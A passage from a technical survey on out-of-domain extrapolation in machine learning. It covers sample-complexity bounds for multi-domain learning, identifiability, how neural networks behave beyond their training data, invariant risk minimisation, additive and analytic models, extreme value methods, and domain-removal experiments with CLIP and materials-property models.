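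In the blood-test example, suppose every training hospital is like A and b = 0.25. Cutoffs 1 and 2 both remain possible. At a new hospital where every patient has level 1 and is ill, cutoff 1 is always right and cutoff 2 is always wrong. The guarantee therefore only limits the error to at most 1, which is true of any classifier. No method could do better without further assumptions, since none of the training hospitals had a patient with level 1. Adding more hospitals like A would not help, but adding one like B would eliminate cutoff 2.

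### How much data the survivors require

In the worst case over model classes of VC dimension d, finding a model that meets this requirement with k training domains takes about

$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2}\cdot k\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)$$

labelled examples in total, up to logarithmic factors. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu also study a relaxed version, in which a model survives if it exceeds b on no more than a share γ of the training domains. The number of examples is then about

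$$\frac{b}{(b-a)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big),$$

which does not depend on k.

With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, the first factor is 0.10/0.0025 = 40. For 100 hospitals and d = 100, the strict version needs about 40 × 100 × 100 = 400,000 examples, or 4,000 per hospital, if we ignore constants, logarithms and the confidence term. With γ = 0.05, the relaxed version needs about 40 × 20 × 100 = 80,000. For 1,000 hospitals the strict figure rises to 4 million, while the relaxed figure stays at 80,000.

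The strict version needs a lot of data because examples from one hospital may not help rule out models that fail at another. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu construct a hard case in which one model has error a at every training hospital. The other models are split into k equal blocks, and those in each block have error slightly above b at one particular hospital and error a at all the others. Only the first model passes at every training hospital, but the learner can rule out a block only with data from that block's hospital, so it needs as many examples from each hospital as it would for a separate learning problem. At the new hospital, the first model is always right and every other model is wrong half the time.

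The relaxed version needs less data because its guarantee is weaker. In the same hard case, each model fails at no more than one hospital in 100, so setting γ = 0.05, which allows failure at five in 100, rules out none of them. The guaranteed error at the new hospital is then about 0.5, no better than tossing a coin. The relaxation makes sense if a few training hospitals have faulty data, but it is dangerous if the five hospitals where a model may fail are the ones most like the new clinic.

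One of the two algorithms for the relaxed version repeatedly picks a training domain at random, draws a small batch of examples from it, and records a failure for each model whose error on the batch is above the midpoint of a and b. It returns the model with the fewest failures. A model that does badly on more than a fraction γ of the domains soon accumulates failures, so the learner doesn't have to visit every domain when k is large.

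The relaxed method also needs fewer labelled examples when the domains really are random draws. In Dwork, Hu and Shao's analysis, min-max ERM needs accurate error estimates on every training domain, so the total number of labelled examples grows like k times d. The relaxed method needs a total of order d/γ for fixed error levels. The number of domains still has to grow with the domain shattering dimension, and the bound on the share of new domains where the model fails rises by γ. If that looser bound is acceptable, the same number of labelled scans can cover many more hospitals, with only a few scans from each.

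One might expect a few labelled patients from the new hospital to reduce the need for training data. In the worst case they do not. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that the number of training examples required stays the same, up to a constant factor, until the sample from the new domain reaches the order of

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For d = 100 and ε = 0.05, this is about 40,000 examples, again leaving out constants and the confidence term. With that many, the learner could ignore the other hospitals and learn from the new one alone. Small samples can still help in easier cases. In the blood-test example, a single patient from the new hospital would expose cutoff 2.

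### Guarantees only for the domains seen

*Multi-distribution learning* needs far fewer examples because it makes no promise about new domains. The learner can request examples from any of k domains, and its worst error on those k domains must come within ε of the lowest worst error that any model in the class achieves. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, asked how many examples this takes for a class of VC dimension d. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, gave an algorithm that needs about

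$$\frac{d+k}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound. Peng (2023), in *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning*, reached nearly the same bound at about the same time, with a method that takes far more computation.

Learning on one domain takes about d/ε² examples, and each further domain adds only 1/ε². To achieve this, the learner has to choose which domain to sample next as it goes, since it doesn't know in advance which will be hard. The algorithm's final predictor also picks a model at random from a weighted collection. If the learner must instead return a single model from the class, Zhang and colleagues prove that it can need of order dk/ε² examples. With d = 100 and k = 100, the product dk is 10,000, while the sum d + k is 200.

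Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu note that the smaller bound also applies to their own problem if b > 2a and the class contains the majority vote of any collection of its models. A majority vote is wrong at most twice as often as a randomly chosen model from the collection, so it can also be a survivor.

In the hard case for the strict bound, the class lacks this property, and choosing a model at random can give low error at every training hospital but high error at a new one. With 100 training hospitals, only about 1% of the models do badly at each one. A predictor that picks a model at random from the whole class, without looking at any data, therefore has an error of about 0.051 at every training hospital, compared with a best possible error of 0.05. At the new hospital, it is wrong about half the time.

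## Theory: assumptions that make extrapolation possible

In the blood-test example, we couldn't tell from any amount of data from hospitals like A whether cutoff 1 or cutoff 2 would work at the new hospital. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it. Without further assumptions, the right predictions outside the training region are never identifiable, because changing a function there doesn't affect how well it fits the training data. A theory of extrapolation therefore needs an assumption that rules out most of the functions that fit.

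### A sine curve and a polynomial

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, illustrate the problem with sin(x) and its degree-9 Taylor polynomial,

$$x-\frac{x^3}{3!}+\frac{x^5}{5!}-\frac{x^7}{7!}+\frac{x^9}{9!}.$$

Between −π and π, the two never differ by more than 0.007. At 3π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

Several models were given values of the sine between −π and π and tested between π and 3π. The relative error is the average absolute error divided by the average absolute value of the sine, so a model that always predicts 0 has a relative error of 100%. TabPFN is pretrained for tables and TimesFM for time series, and the weights of both stayed fixed.

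| Model | Input | Error on [−π, π] | Error on [π, 3π] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Neural network | (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | (sin x, cos x) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | x | – | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | x with sin x and cos x added | – | 1.0% |

The coordinates (sin x, cos x) place every x on a circle, with x and x + 2π at the same point. The test interval covers the same circle as the training interval, so no test input lies outside the training support and the task becomes interpolation. The comparison rather favours the new coordinates, because the first of them is the correct answer. Still, the network's error inside the training range was 0.3% with either input, so it did not indicate the difference outside that range.

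The periodic assumption helps only to the extent that the true function is periodic. If the data had come from the polynomial, the models with circular coordinates would have had an error of 99.8%. TimesFM continued the curve as a sine wave even when its data came from the polynomial. SINDy, a method that searches for a short formula, extrapolated the polynomial perfectly from raw x but had an error above 9,999% on the sine.

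A model may also fail to extrapolate even when its inputs are in good coordinates. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 exoplanets that orbit their stars within half the Earth-Sun distance, and tested them on 481 that orbit farther out. With logarithms as inputs, linear regression had an error of 3.8% on the outer planets. A neural network with the same inputs fitted the inner planets about as well, but its error on the outer ones was 60.9%, not far below the 79.0% of a network that wasn't given logarithms.

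Using the right coordinates for only some variables can be worse than using them for none, as happened on a function of four coupled variables. On an artificial periodic function, coordinates with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.258 outside the training range, which was better than raw inputs (0.554) but much worse than the right frequency (0.008). Inside the range, the wrong frequency had a lower error than the right one (0.004 against 0.008).

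### Can training data choose between the candidates?

Suppose the truth is one of two known functions whose root-mean-square difference over the training region is δ. The learner has n examples from that region, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Aguilar and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the two functions, any rule for choosing between them is right with probability at most

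$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\delta}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training loss, cross-validation and accuracy on held-out data from the same region are all rules of this kind.

To see why, we can fix the inputs. Each function then predicts a list of n answers, which is a point in n-dimensional space, and noise scatters the observed answers around the true point. The best rule picks the point nearer to the observed answers. The two points are typically about √n·δ apart, and the rule errs when noise moves the observed answers more than halfway towards the wrong one.

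For the sine and the polynomial, δ is about 0.0015. With noise of 0.1, the bound is 59% for 1,000 examples, only slightly better than chance, and 99% for 100,000. Enough data can therefore separate two functions that differ at all on the training region, but if they agree exactly there, the bound stays at 50% however large n is.

The sine experiments had no noise, and Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge that the proposition does not restrict anything in that case. Cross-validation still selected the circular coordinates in only 81.3% of 300 trials with the sine, and wrongly selected a polynomial in the rest. The candidates were circular coordinates, polynomials of degree 7 or 9, and raw x. Validation on a strip just outside the training range selected the circular coordinates every time, because the candidates' predictions diverge quickly there. This method requires labelled examples from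 the strip, and it cannot detect an assumption that fails only farther out.

### What networks do beyond the data

A neural network extrapolates in a way that depends on its architecture and training, even without an explicit assumption about the region beyond its data. The ReLU activation function returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many kinks, so along any straight path away from the data, its output is linear beyond the last kink. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved that trained ReLU networks converge to linear functions along every direction from the origin. They also showed that such networks can extrapolate linear targets if the training data are varied enough. Their proof uses an approximation that describes the training of very wide networks.

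*Exactness at Inference* reports an experiment with the function x². Networks with 64 hidden units learned it on [−3, 3] and then made predictions on [−6, 6]. All three fitted the training range closely, but they left the curve in different ways:

- ReLU continues at roughly the slope of the curve at its edge, which is 6 at x = 3. The line 6x − 9 gives 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36.
- The sigmoid activation function has an upper and a lower limit. Its network levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
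- GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models, stayed closest to the curve up to 6 but also became linear farther out. At x = 200 and x = −200 it gave about 1,100 and 1,180 instead of 40,000.

A single GELU unit grows on one side and goes flat on the other. The units that fit x² have input weights of both signs, so each side has its own group of growing units and the network can grow on both. In a wider test, 14 of 15 GELU networks grew without limit on both sides.

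By contrast, a ReLU network can extrapolate |x| with almost no error. |x| consists of two straight lines, and if the training interval includes the kink at 0, the training data cover part of both. *Exactness at Inference* separates two requirements. The network must be able to represent the function, and the data must determine which representable function it is. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three of them would not determine the other forty-seven.

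As inputs become less familiar, the predictions of networks with many inputs often drift towards a constant instead. *Exactness at Inference* cites a study by Kang and colleagues that found this on eight datasets. The constant was close to the best single prediction for the whole training set. For a classifier trained with the usual logarithmic loss, the best single prediction is the label frequencies, so on very strange scans a tumour detector would tend to report the share of tumours in its training set. *Exactness at Inference* attributes the difference from the x² experiment to bounded outputs, normalisation inside the network and high-dimensional inputs.

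### Invariance across domains

Several training domains can rule out candidates that a single domain cannot. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), uses them to look for a relationship that stays the same. The model consists of a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w on top of it. The same w must be the best choice for these features in every training domain:

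$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every } e.$$

In Coloured MNIST, the probability that a green digit is "high" is 0.8 in one training domain and 0.9 in the other, so colour fails the condition. Shape passes because the corresponding probability is 0.75 in both. This works only if the classifier outputs probabilities. If it returns only a label, "green means high" is the best rule in both domains, and colour passes too.

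If the label has the same relationship to the chosen features in the new domain, w is guaranteed to remain the best classifier for those features, however much everything else changes. But features may pass in all the training domains by accident.

Suppose two irrelevant markings on a scan have average strengths of 1 and 3 for ill patients at hospital A, and 3 and 1 at hospital B. For healthy patients the signs are reversed, and the random spread is the same everywhere. Neither marking has the same relationship to illness at both hospitals, but their sum averages 4 for ill patients and −4 for healthy ones at both. A model that uses the sum therefore satisfies the IRM condition and has lower training risk than one that ignores it. At a third hospital, where both markings average −2 for ill patients, the sum points to the wrong diagnosis. Including that hospital in the training data would have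 ruled out the model that uses the sum.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski made a general version of this argument in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), before their work on the repeated game. In their model, some features have a stable relationship to the label and d others do not. With linear representations, IRM can fail unless there are more than d training domains. An image may contain thousands of unstable features, but no dataset has thousands of hospitals to use as training domains.

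Their result for non-linear representations is worse. They construct a model that uses only the stable features on nearly all the training data but uses all features, as ERM would, on inputs far from those data. Its violation of the IRM condition is tiny, so its training objective is almost the same as the intended solution's, but in a sufficiently different domain it fails in the same way as ERM. As in the sine example, the two models agree where there are data and differ elsewhere. Training data can reveal which relationships vary among the training domains, but a relationship that is stable across them may still fail at the next hospital.

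### Additive functions

Restricting the class of functions can determine a model's predictions for new combinations of familiar values. Suppose recovery takes 10 days for young patients on treatment A, 14 for old patients on A, and 13 for young patients on B. If the effects of age and treatment add up, old patients on B need 17 days. But if B works badly in old patients, they might need 25 days, and the other three groups would still have the same recovery times.

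Dong and Ma (2023), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, proved a guarantee for functions of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(x_i),$$

where each f_i may be any function of its own feature or group of features. Each feature must have nearly the same distribution in training and test data, but the combinations can be very different. The features must also not be too closely tied together in the training data.

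A simplified version of the argument shows why. The gap h between the learned function and the true one is also additive. Leave out its constant part and write it as a sum of terms h_i, each with mean zero. Large terms could cancel on the training data and fail to cancel on the test data. Suppose the training distribution P limits such cancellation, in the sense that

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\sum_i h_i\Big)^2\Big]\ge c\sum_i\mathbb{E}_P[h_i^2]$$

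for some c > 0 and all possible terms. If every feature has the same distribution under the test distribution Q, each $\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$ is the same there, and the squared error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h^2]\le\frac{k}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h^2].$$

For two jointly Gaussian features with correlation 0.9, c is 0.1, so the test error can be at most 20 times the training error. If every square in the training data is red and every ellipse is yellow, shape and colour are interchangeable, so c is 0 and the guarantee no longer applies.

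A user can measure how strongly the features depend on each other in the training data, and can compare each feature's distribution there with its distribution in unlabelled data from the new domain. Additivity is harder to check, because the training data can reveal interactions only in the feature combinations they contain.

### Interactions that single-factor data do not show

The hardest case of this kind is a training set in which only one factor varies at a time, as when data on single drugs are used to predict the effect of pairs. If the average response to doses x₁ and x₂ is $e^{x_1+x_2}$, the additive function $e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}-1$ fits the single-drug data equally well. But when both doses are 1, the additive function gives 4.4, while the true average is 7.4.

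*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* assumes that random variation acts inside the interaction, as in $e^{x_1+x_2+\varepsilon}$. A dose of 1 of the first drug with ε = 1 then has the same effect as a dose of 1 of both drugs with ε = 0. Responses typical of the combination therefore already occur, though rarely, among cells that received one drug. The method fits the whole distribution of responses at each dose instead of only the average, so it can learn from these rare cases. Its model is

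$$Y=\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^{\top}x+h_k(\varepsilon)\big),$$

where the first sum contains the separate effects and the second the interactions.

The paper proves that single-factor data determine the responses to all combinations within the tested dose ranges, under a long list of conditions. The interaction terms must together increase with ε, each g_k must be built from exponentials and polynomials without being a plain polynomial, and each interaction must involve its own set of at least two factors. The last condition matters even in the two-drug example. The response

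$$e^{x_1+\varepsilon}+e^{x_2+\varepsilon}-e^{\varepsilon}$$

has exactly the same distribution as $e^{x_1+x_2+\varepsilon}$ whenever either dose is zero, but a different one when both are positive. The theorem excludes it because its noisy terms each involve at most one drug. No amount of single-drug data could exclude it.

Results on real data were mixed. On one screen of cancer drugs, the new method trained on 11,856 single-drug measurements and predicted 358,560 measurements of drug pairs. Its squared error was 1.05 times the variance of the training responses, compared with 1.68 for an additive neural model and 2.52 for an ordinary network. On the larger ALMANAC screen, the additive model had the lowest error (0.73), followed by the ordinary network (0.81) and the new method (0.82). In another test, the task was to predict a network's error rate under joint changes to five settings, from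 39 trials that changed one setting at a time. The new method had the lowest error on seven of eight datasets, once by a negligible margin. The neural networks in these experiments do not enforce all the conditions of the theorem.

### Analytic continuation

Smoothness does not solve the identifiability problem, because a function with infinitely many derivatives can equal the sine up to π and then depart from it. Requiring the function to be *holomorphic*, meaning that it extends to complex numbers and has a convergent power series around every point, rules this out. Two holomorphic functions that agree on an interval also agree wherever both can be continued from it.

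However, the agreement has to be exact. The Chebyshev polynomial of degree 10 stays between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1] but reaches about 7,560 at 1.5. Adding a ten-thousandth of it to a function changes the training values by at most 0.0001 but changes the value at 1.5 by about 0.76. Stable extrapolation therefore also requires a limit on how large the function can become in the complex plane.

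Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the Danger Zone*, work out how far one can then go. For a single variable with training data on [−1, 1] and test inputs up to ω, define

$$\zeta(\omega)=\omega+\sqrt{\omega^2-1}.$$

Polynomial fits converge if ζ(ω) < ρ, where ρ is the size of the largest ellipse around the training interval inside which the function is holomorphic. For 1/(1 + x²), ρ is 2.41, so the fits converge only up to about 1.41. This limit comes from the imaginary numbers i and −i, where the denominator is zero, although the function is smooth at 1.41.

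Their main results concern functions of many, even infinitely many, variables. Each variable i has a number b_i, which is larger the less smooth the function is in that variable, and ε sets the size of the complex region on which the function is holomorphic and bounded. For test inputs with variable i between −ω_i and ω_i, the main condition is

$$\sum_i b_i\left(\zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p-1}-1\right)<\varepsilon$$

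for some p between 0 and 1. The terms $b_i\,\zeta(\omega_i)^{2/p-1}$ must also shrink fast enough as i grows. With m training examples drawn uniformly from the training box and errors e in their labels, the largest error anywhere in the test box is then, with high probability, at most of order

$$\left(\frac{m}{\log^4 m}\right)^{1-1/p}+\frac{\|e\|_2}{\log^2 m}.$$

A smaller p gives a faster rate but a smaller test box. With p = ½, the first term falls almost as fast as 1/m, but ω must stay below 1.027 if the b_i sum to ε and every variable has the same range. With 100 variables, even this small enlargement puts about 93% of the test box outside the training box. Adcock and colleagues call this a blessing of high dimensionality, because the error falls at the same rate throughout the test box as inside the training box.

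If later variables matter less and less, their test ranges can grow without limit, but the error then falls more slowly. For instance, if b_i is a small constant times i⁻³ and the range of variable i grows like √i, the error falls roughly like m^(−0.75), compared with m^(−2) inside the training range. Label errors also weaken the guarantee more than one might expect. For p = ½, with label errors of up to one in a million, the guaranteed accuracy is only of order one in ten thousand.

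Adcock and colleagues note that many solutions of differential equations depend on their parameters in this smooth way, but they call holomorphy a strong assumption. It excludes |x|, which a ReLU network extrapolates easily, but allows x², which a ReLU network fails to extrapolate and a polynomial fits trivially. Their polynomial method is generally impractical to compute, and the networks in their theorems are built specially to imitate polynomials. The method is easier to apply because it does not require the b_i or ε, but a user who does not know them cannot tell whether the test box satisfies the condition.

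A weaker smoothness assumption gives a range of possible answers instead of one prediction. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin, 2026) describes a method by Pfister and Bühlmann that assumes the derivatives of some chosen order are no more extreme outside the training region than inside it. The slope of the sine between −π and π lies between −1 and 1, so under this assumption its value half a unit beyond π must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The true value is −0.48. Two units beyond π, the bounds are −2 and 2, wider than the sine's whole range.

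### Regular behaviour in the tails

Extreme value theory deals with inputs or outcomes larger than almost any in the data. Above a high threshold, most standard distributions have nearly the same form, the generalised Pareto distribution, which has one parameter for scale and one for the heaviness of the tail. A learner can estimate both from the largest observations and then extrapolate, but the result is sensitive to the tail parameter. If 1% of values exceed the threshold, the level that only one value in 10,000 exceeds is 4.6 scale units above the threshold when the tail parameter is 0, and 18 when it is 0.5.

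Engelke and colleagues review a classification result by Jalalzai and colleagues about inputs far from the origin, after each measurement is put on a standard scale. If both classes have sufficiently regular tails and neither becomes negligible compared with the other, the best prediction far from the origin depends only on the direction x/‖x‖. A learner can therefore train on only the directions of the k most extreme examples and apply the same rule farther out. The rule's error approaches the lowest achievable error as the distance grows. The learned rule's accuracy depends on k, which is much smaller than the full sample size.

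Buriticá and Engelke proposed a regression method called *progression*, which transforms the input and the outcome so that both follow a Laplace distribution. In many models, the median outcome is then approximately linear in the input when the input is large. They show that the relative error stays bounded beyond the range of the data, but only up to a limit that depends on the sample size.

Users can raise the threshold and check whether the estimates stabilise, but each increase leaves fewer observations, and the theorems concern behaviour beyond the largest one. The theory also assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it applies better to rare patients at a hospital in the training data than to ordinary patients at a new one. If the new hospital reports its measurements in smaller units, ordinary patients there will look extreme, and a rule learned from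 truly extreme patients may not hold for them.

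## Controlled experiments: removing a domain from the training data

To measure how much a model depends on a domain, researchers can delete that domain from the training data, retrain the model, and test both versions on the missing domain. The two training sets should otherwise match, especially in size. The experiment requires no assumption about how domains are related, but researchers must find and delete every example of the domain, which is hard in a collection of hundreds of millions of web images.

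### Sketches and paintings in web data

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, learns from captioned images to give each image an embedding similar to its caption's. It classifies a new image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and picking the closest match. Earlier classifiers, trained on ImageNet photographs, did much worse on sketches and paintings than on photographs, while CLIP did well on all three. Either training on a great variety of photographs had enabled CLIP to recognise objects in any style, or its training data already contained many sketches and paintings.

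An earlier experiment removed web images that closely resembled the test images from CLIP's training data, and its accuracy fell only slightly. That ruled out duplicated test images as the main explanation for CLIP's accuracy, but it did not rule out *domain contamination*, where the training data contains other examples from the test domain. If a test set contains a sketch of a violin, this pruning deletes near copies of the sketch but keeps sketches of other violins. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found that at least 6.4% of the 187 million images left after the pruning were *renditions*, their term for sketches, paintings, clipart and similar images.

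To remove renditions altogether, they started from LAION-200M, a set of 200 million captioned web images without near duplicates. They labelled 19,000 of these images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by texture. They counted an image as natural if it kept fine surface detail and as a rendition if its surfaces were flat or simplified. They then trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set the thresholds so that, for both natural images and renditions, 98% of the validation images given that label were correctly classified. At these strict thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural validation images and 35% of the renditions. They then applied the classifiers to the whole collection to produce LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million, leaving nearly two thirds of the collection in neither set.

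By this count, at least 7.9% of the web images are renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. With the classifiers' default thresholds, the figures are 13.9% and 1.2%. The share in the web data may be higher still, because renditions made up 26% of a random sample of 19,000 images labelled by hand.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on several sets of 57 million images. They also used the classifiers to clean the test sets, some of which mixed photographs with renditions. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

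| Training data | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million of them replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million of them replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the web data | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in the training data, accuracy on renditions falls by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rises slightly. The abstract concludes that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion of OOD [out-of-domain] generalization". That goes a little too far. The test sets have hundreds of classes, so guessing would be right less than 1% of the time, and the model still gets 17.8% of renditions right. CLIP does transfer something from photographs to drawings, but most of its success on drawings depends on having trained on drawings.

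The comparison has two weaknesses, which probably don't change this conclusion. First, Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not match the kinds of object in the two filtered sets, so the renditions may have supplied objects that are rare in the photographs. In that case, replacing natural images with renditions should also have raised accuracy on photographs, but accuracy fell slightly. Second, an error rate of 2% in 57 million images would leave about a million that are not clearly natural. Any renditions among them would have helped the natural-only model, so the real effect of removal may be larger than measured.

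Training on more photographs did not close the gap. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller training sets, down to 4 million images, each time using a random web sample of the same size. At every size, the natural-only model was about 0.4 times as accurate as the model trained on the random sample on most rendition test sets. They expect the same ratio for larger training sets, but they tested only a fourteenfold range of sizes.

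They also varied the ratio of renditions to photographs while keeping the total size fixed. The paper's text puts the best ratio between 1:3 and 1:1, but a figure caption puts it between 1:1 and 3:1, so the two ranges overlap only at 1:1. In another test, they added renditions to a fixed set of photographs. Models trained on more photographs needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, but an extra rendition helped far more than an extra photograph.

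### Other drawing styles as substitutes

Removing every kind of rendition at once doesn't show whether a model needs sketches to recognise sketches, or whether clipart and paintings would be enough. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this with DomainNet, a dataset that shows 345 kinds of object in six styles. They trained CLIP models on captioned ImageNet photographs plus selected parts of DomainNet, and tested them on 15 kinds of object in one style. For each test style, they kept the training sets about the same size, except for a photographs-only set that was slightly smaller.

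| Training data | Clipart | Infographic | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| Photographs and the other styles | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Photographs, and the test style for the other 330 objects | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| All of the above | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
| All of the above, and the 15 objects in the test style | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

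Adding other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though the data contained no DomainNet sketches. Most of the gain came from clipart and paintings, while infographics and quickdraw (very simple doodles) added little or slightly reduced accuracy. Sketches were the most useful addition when the model was tested on clipart. Variety therefore helps mainly when some of the added styles resemble the new one.

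Whether CLIP "generalises to unseen domains" depends on how broadly one defines a domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues would call the second row contaminated, because they count clipart, paintings and sketches as one domain, whereas Kempf and colleagues treat sketches as an unseen domain in that row. The measurements are compatible. CLIP performs moderately well on a new drawing style after training on similar ones, and badly on drawings of any kind after training only on photographs.

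Variety can also lower accuracy when the test style is known in advance. Training on photographs plus sketches of all 345 objects gave 50.3% accuracy on the 15 test objects, compared with 44.3% when every style was included. This is probably because the total size of the training set was fixed, so the other styles replaced some of the sketches.

The third and fourth rows are more surprising, because adding sketches of 330 objects did not help the model recognise sketches of the other 15. It had trained on photographs of those 15, so it only had to combine a familiar style with a familiar object, which Schott and colleagues call composition. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was using a shortcut. It chooses among all 345 objects, and since every sketch in its training data shows one of 330, it can learn that sketches never show the other 15. They tested this by replacing the sketches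 with sketches of objects outside the 345 options. Accuracy rose from 28.1% to 36.9% with the other styles present, and from 19.2% to 27.1% without them. Similarly, if a hospital contributes scans of only some diseases, a model might learn that the hospital's patients never have the others.

This may also explain why deleting near copies of test images reduced performance so little. The pruned web data still contained other sketches, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model combined what it learned from them with what it had learned about the objects. They add that other explanations are possible.

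Even the combination failed on quickdraw. A model that trained on doodles of 330 objects recognised 50.7% of new doodles of those objects but only 1.7% of doodles of the other 15. Half of the captions had named the style. When Kempf and colleagues used captions that never did, the embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other styles, but accuracy on the 15 objects was 0.7%. Doodles also shared fewer important neurons with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. If the network processes doodles separately, it can't apply to them what it has learned about an object from photographs or sketches. This explanation fits the measurements, but it is based on one unusual style.

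### How many combinations a model needs

DomainNet has a fixed set of six styles. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, used simple images in which they could vary the number of values of two attributes, such as colour and shape. With n colours and n shapes, there are n² combinations. The training set contains k combinations for each value, and the test set contains the rest. If n = 4 and k = 2, the model trains on 8 combinations and is tested on the other 8.

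More images of the same combinations did not improve accuracy on new ones, while more values and more combinations did. With little diversity, networks relied on misleading features. With a lot of it, they developed *linearly factored* embeddings, in which the embedding of an image is the sum of one vector for its colour and one for its shape. In that case a few combinations determine the others, for example

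$$u_{\text{blue square}} = u_{\text{red square}} - u_{\text{red circle}} + u_{\text{blue circle}}.$$

Uselis and colleagues prove that if embeddings are additive, two combinations per value are enough for perfect accuracy on all unseen combinations. The theory of recovery times and treatments makes the same assumption about outcomes. But the combinations must link the values together. If red and blue occur only with squares and circles, and green and yellow only with triangles and stars, adding and subtracting the embeddings of these combinations cannot give the embedding of a red triangle.

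Large pretrained models have this structure only in part. CLIP and DINO, a model trained on images without captions, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect. Their training data may not be diverse enough in this sense, since many plausible adjective-noun pairs, such as "melted apple", hardly ever occur in LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million images. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) found that, across several pretrained models, accuracy on unseen combinations tended to be higher when embeddings were closer to the additive form.

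Ordinary test accuracy, which measures performance on familiar combinations, is a poor guide to how diverse a training set needs to be. In *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), models answered questions about images of simple scenes. As the training data became less diverse, accuracy on new combinations fell, while accuracy on familiar ones rose because there were fewer of them to learn.

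Researchers do not fully agree on whether better data are enough. Uselis and colleagues found no benefit from replacing their convolutional network with a transformer. But after training more than 5,000 models, Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025) argue in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* that general-purpose architectures lack the necessary built-in assumptions. They report that a network designed to treat attributes separately improved accuracy by 23% over baselines. Both could be right, since a transformer is also a general-purpose architecture.

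### Leaving out chemical elements

In the largest set of removal experiments, the domains are groups of materials. Li and colleagues used three databases of calculated properties, with between 76,000 and about a million materials each. The main property to predict was formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements. In each of over 700 tasks, they removed one group from the training data and tested on it. A group was all materials with a certain element, with any element from a certain row or column of the periodic table, or with a certain kind of crystal symmetry.

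The five model types ranged from random forests and boosted trees, which combine many decision trees, to a neural network based on electron density, a graph neural network called ALIGNN, and a language model called LLM-Prop that reads a text description of each crystal. Li and colleagues did not run LLM-Prop on some large groups of tasks because of the cost. They measured accuracy by

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

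where $\hat y_i$ is the prediction for material i and $\bar y$ is the mean of the true values in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0.

When a single element was removed from the Materials Project training data, R² exceeded 0.95 in 85% of tasks for ALIGNN and in 68% for boosted trees. Removing a type of symmetry reduced accuracy less, and ALIGNN's R² exceeded 0.95 for every symmetry group at the finest level. A slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry class without changing much else, so the training data still contained very similar structures.

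An R² of 0.95 is good, but well below the 0.996 that ALIGNN scored on a random test set from the same database. Relative to the variance of the test data, the squared error at 0.95 is about 12 times as large as at 0.996.

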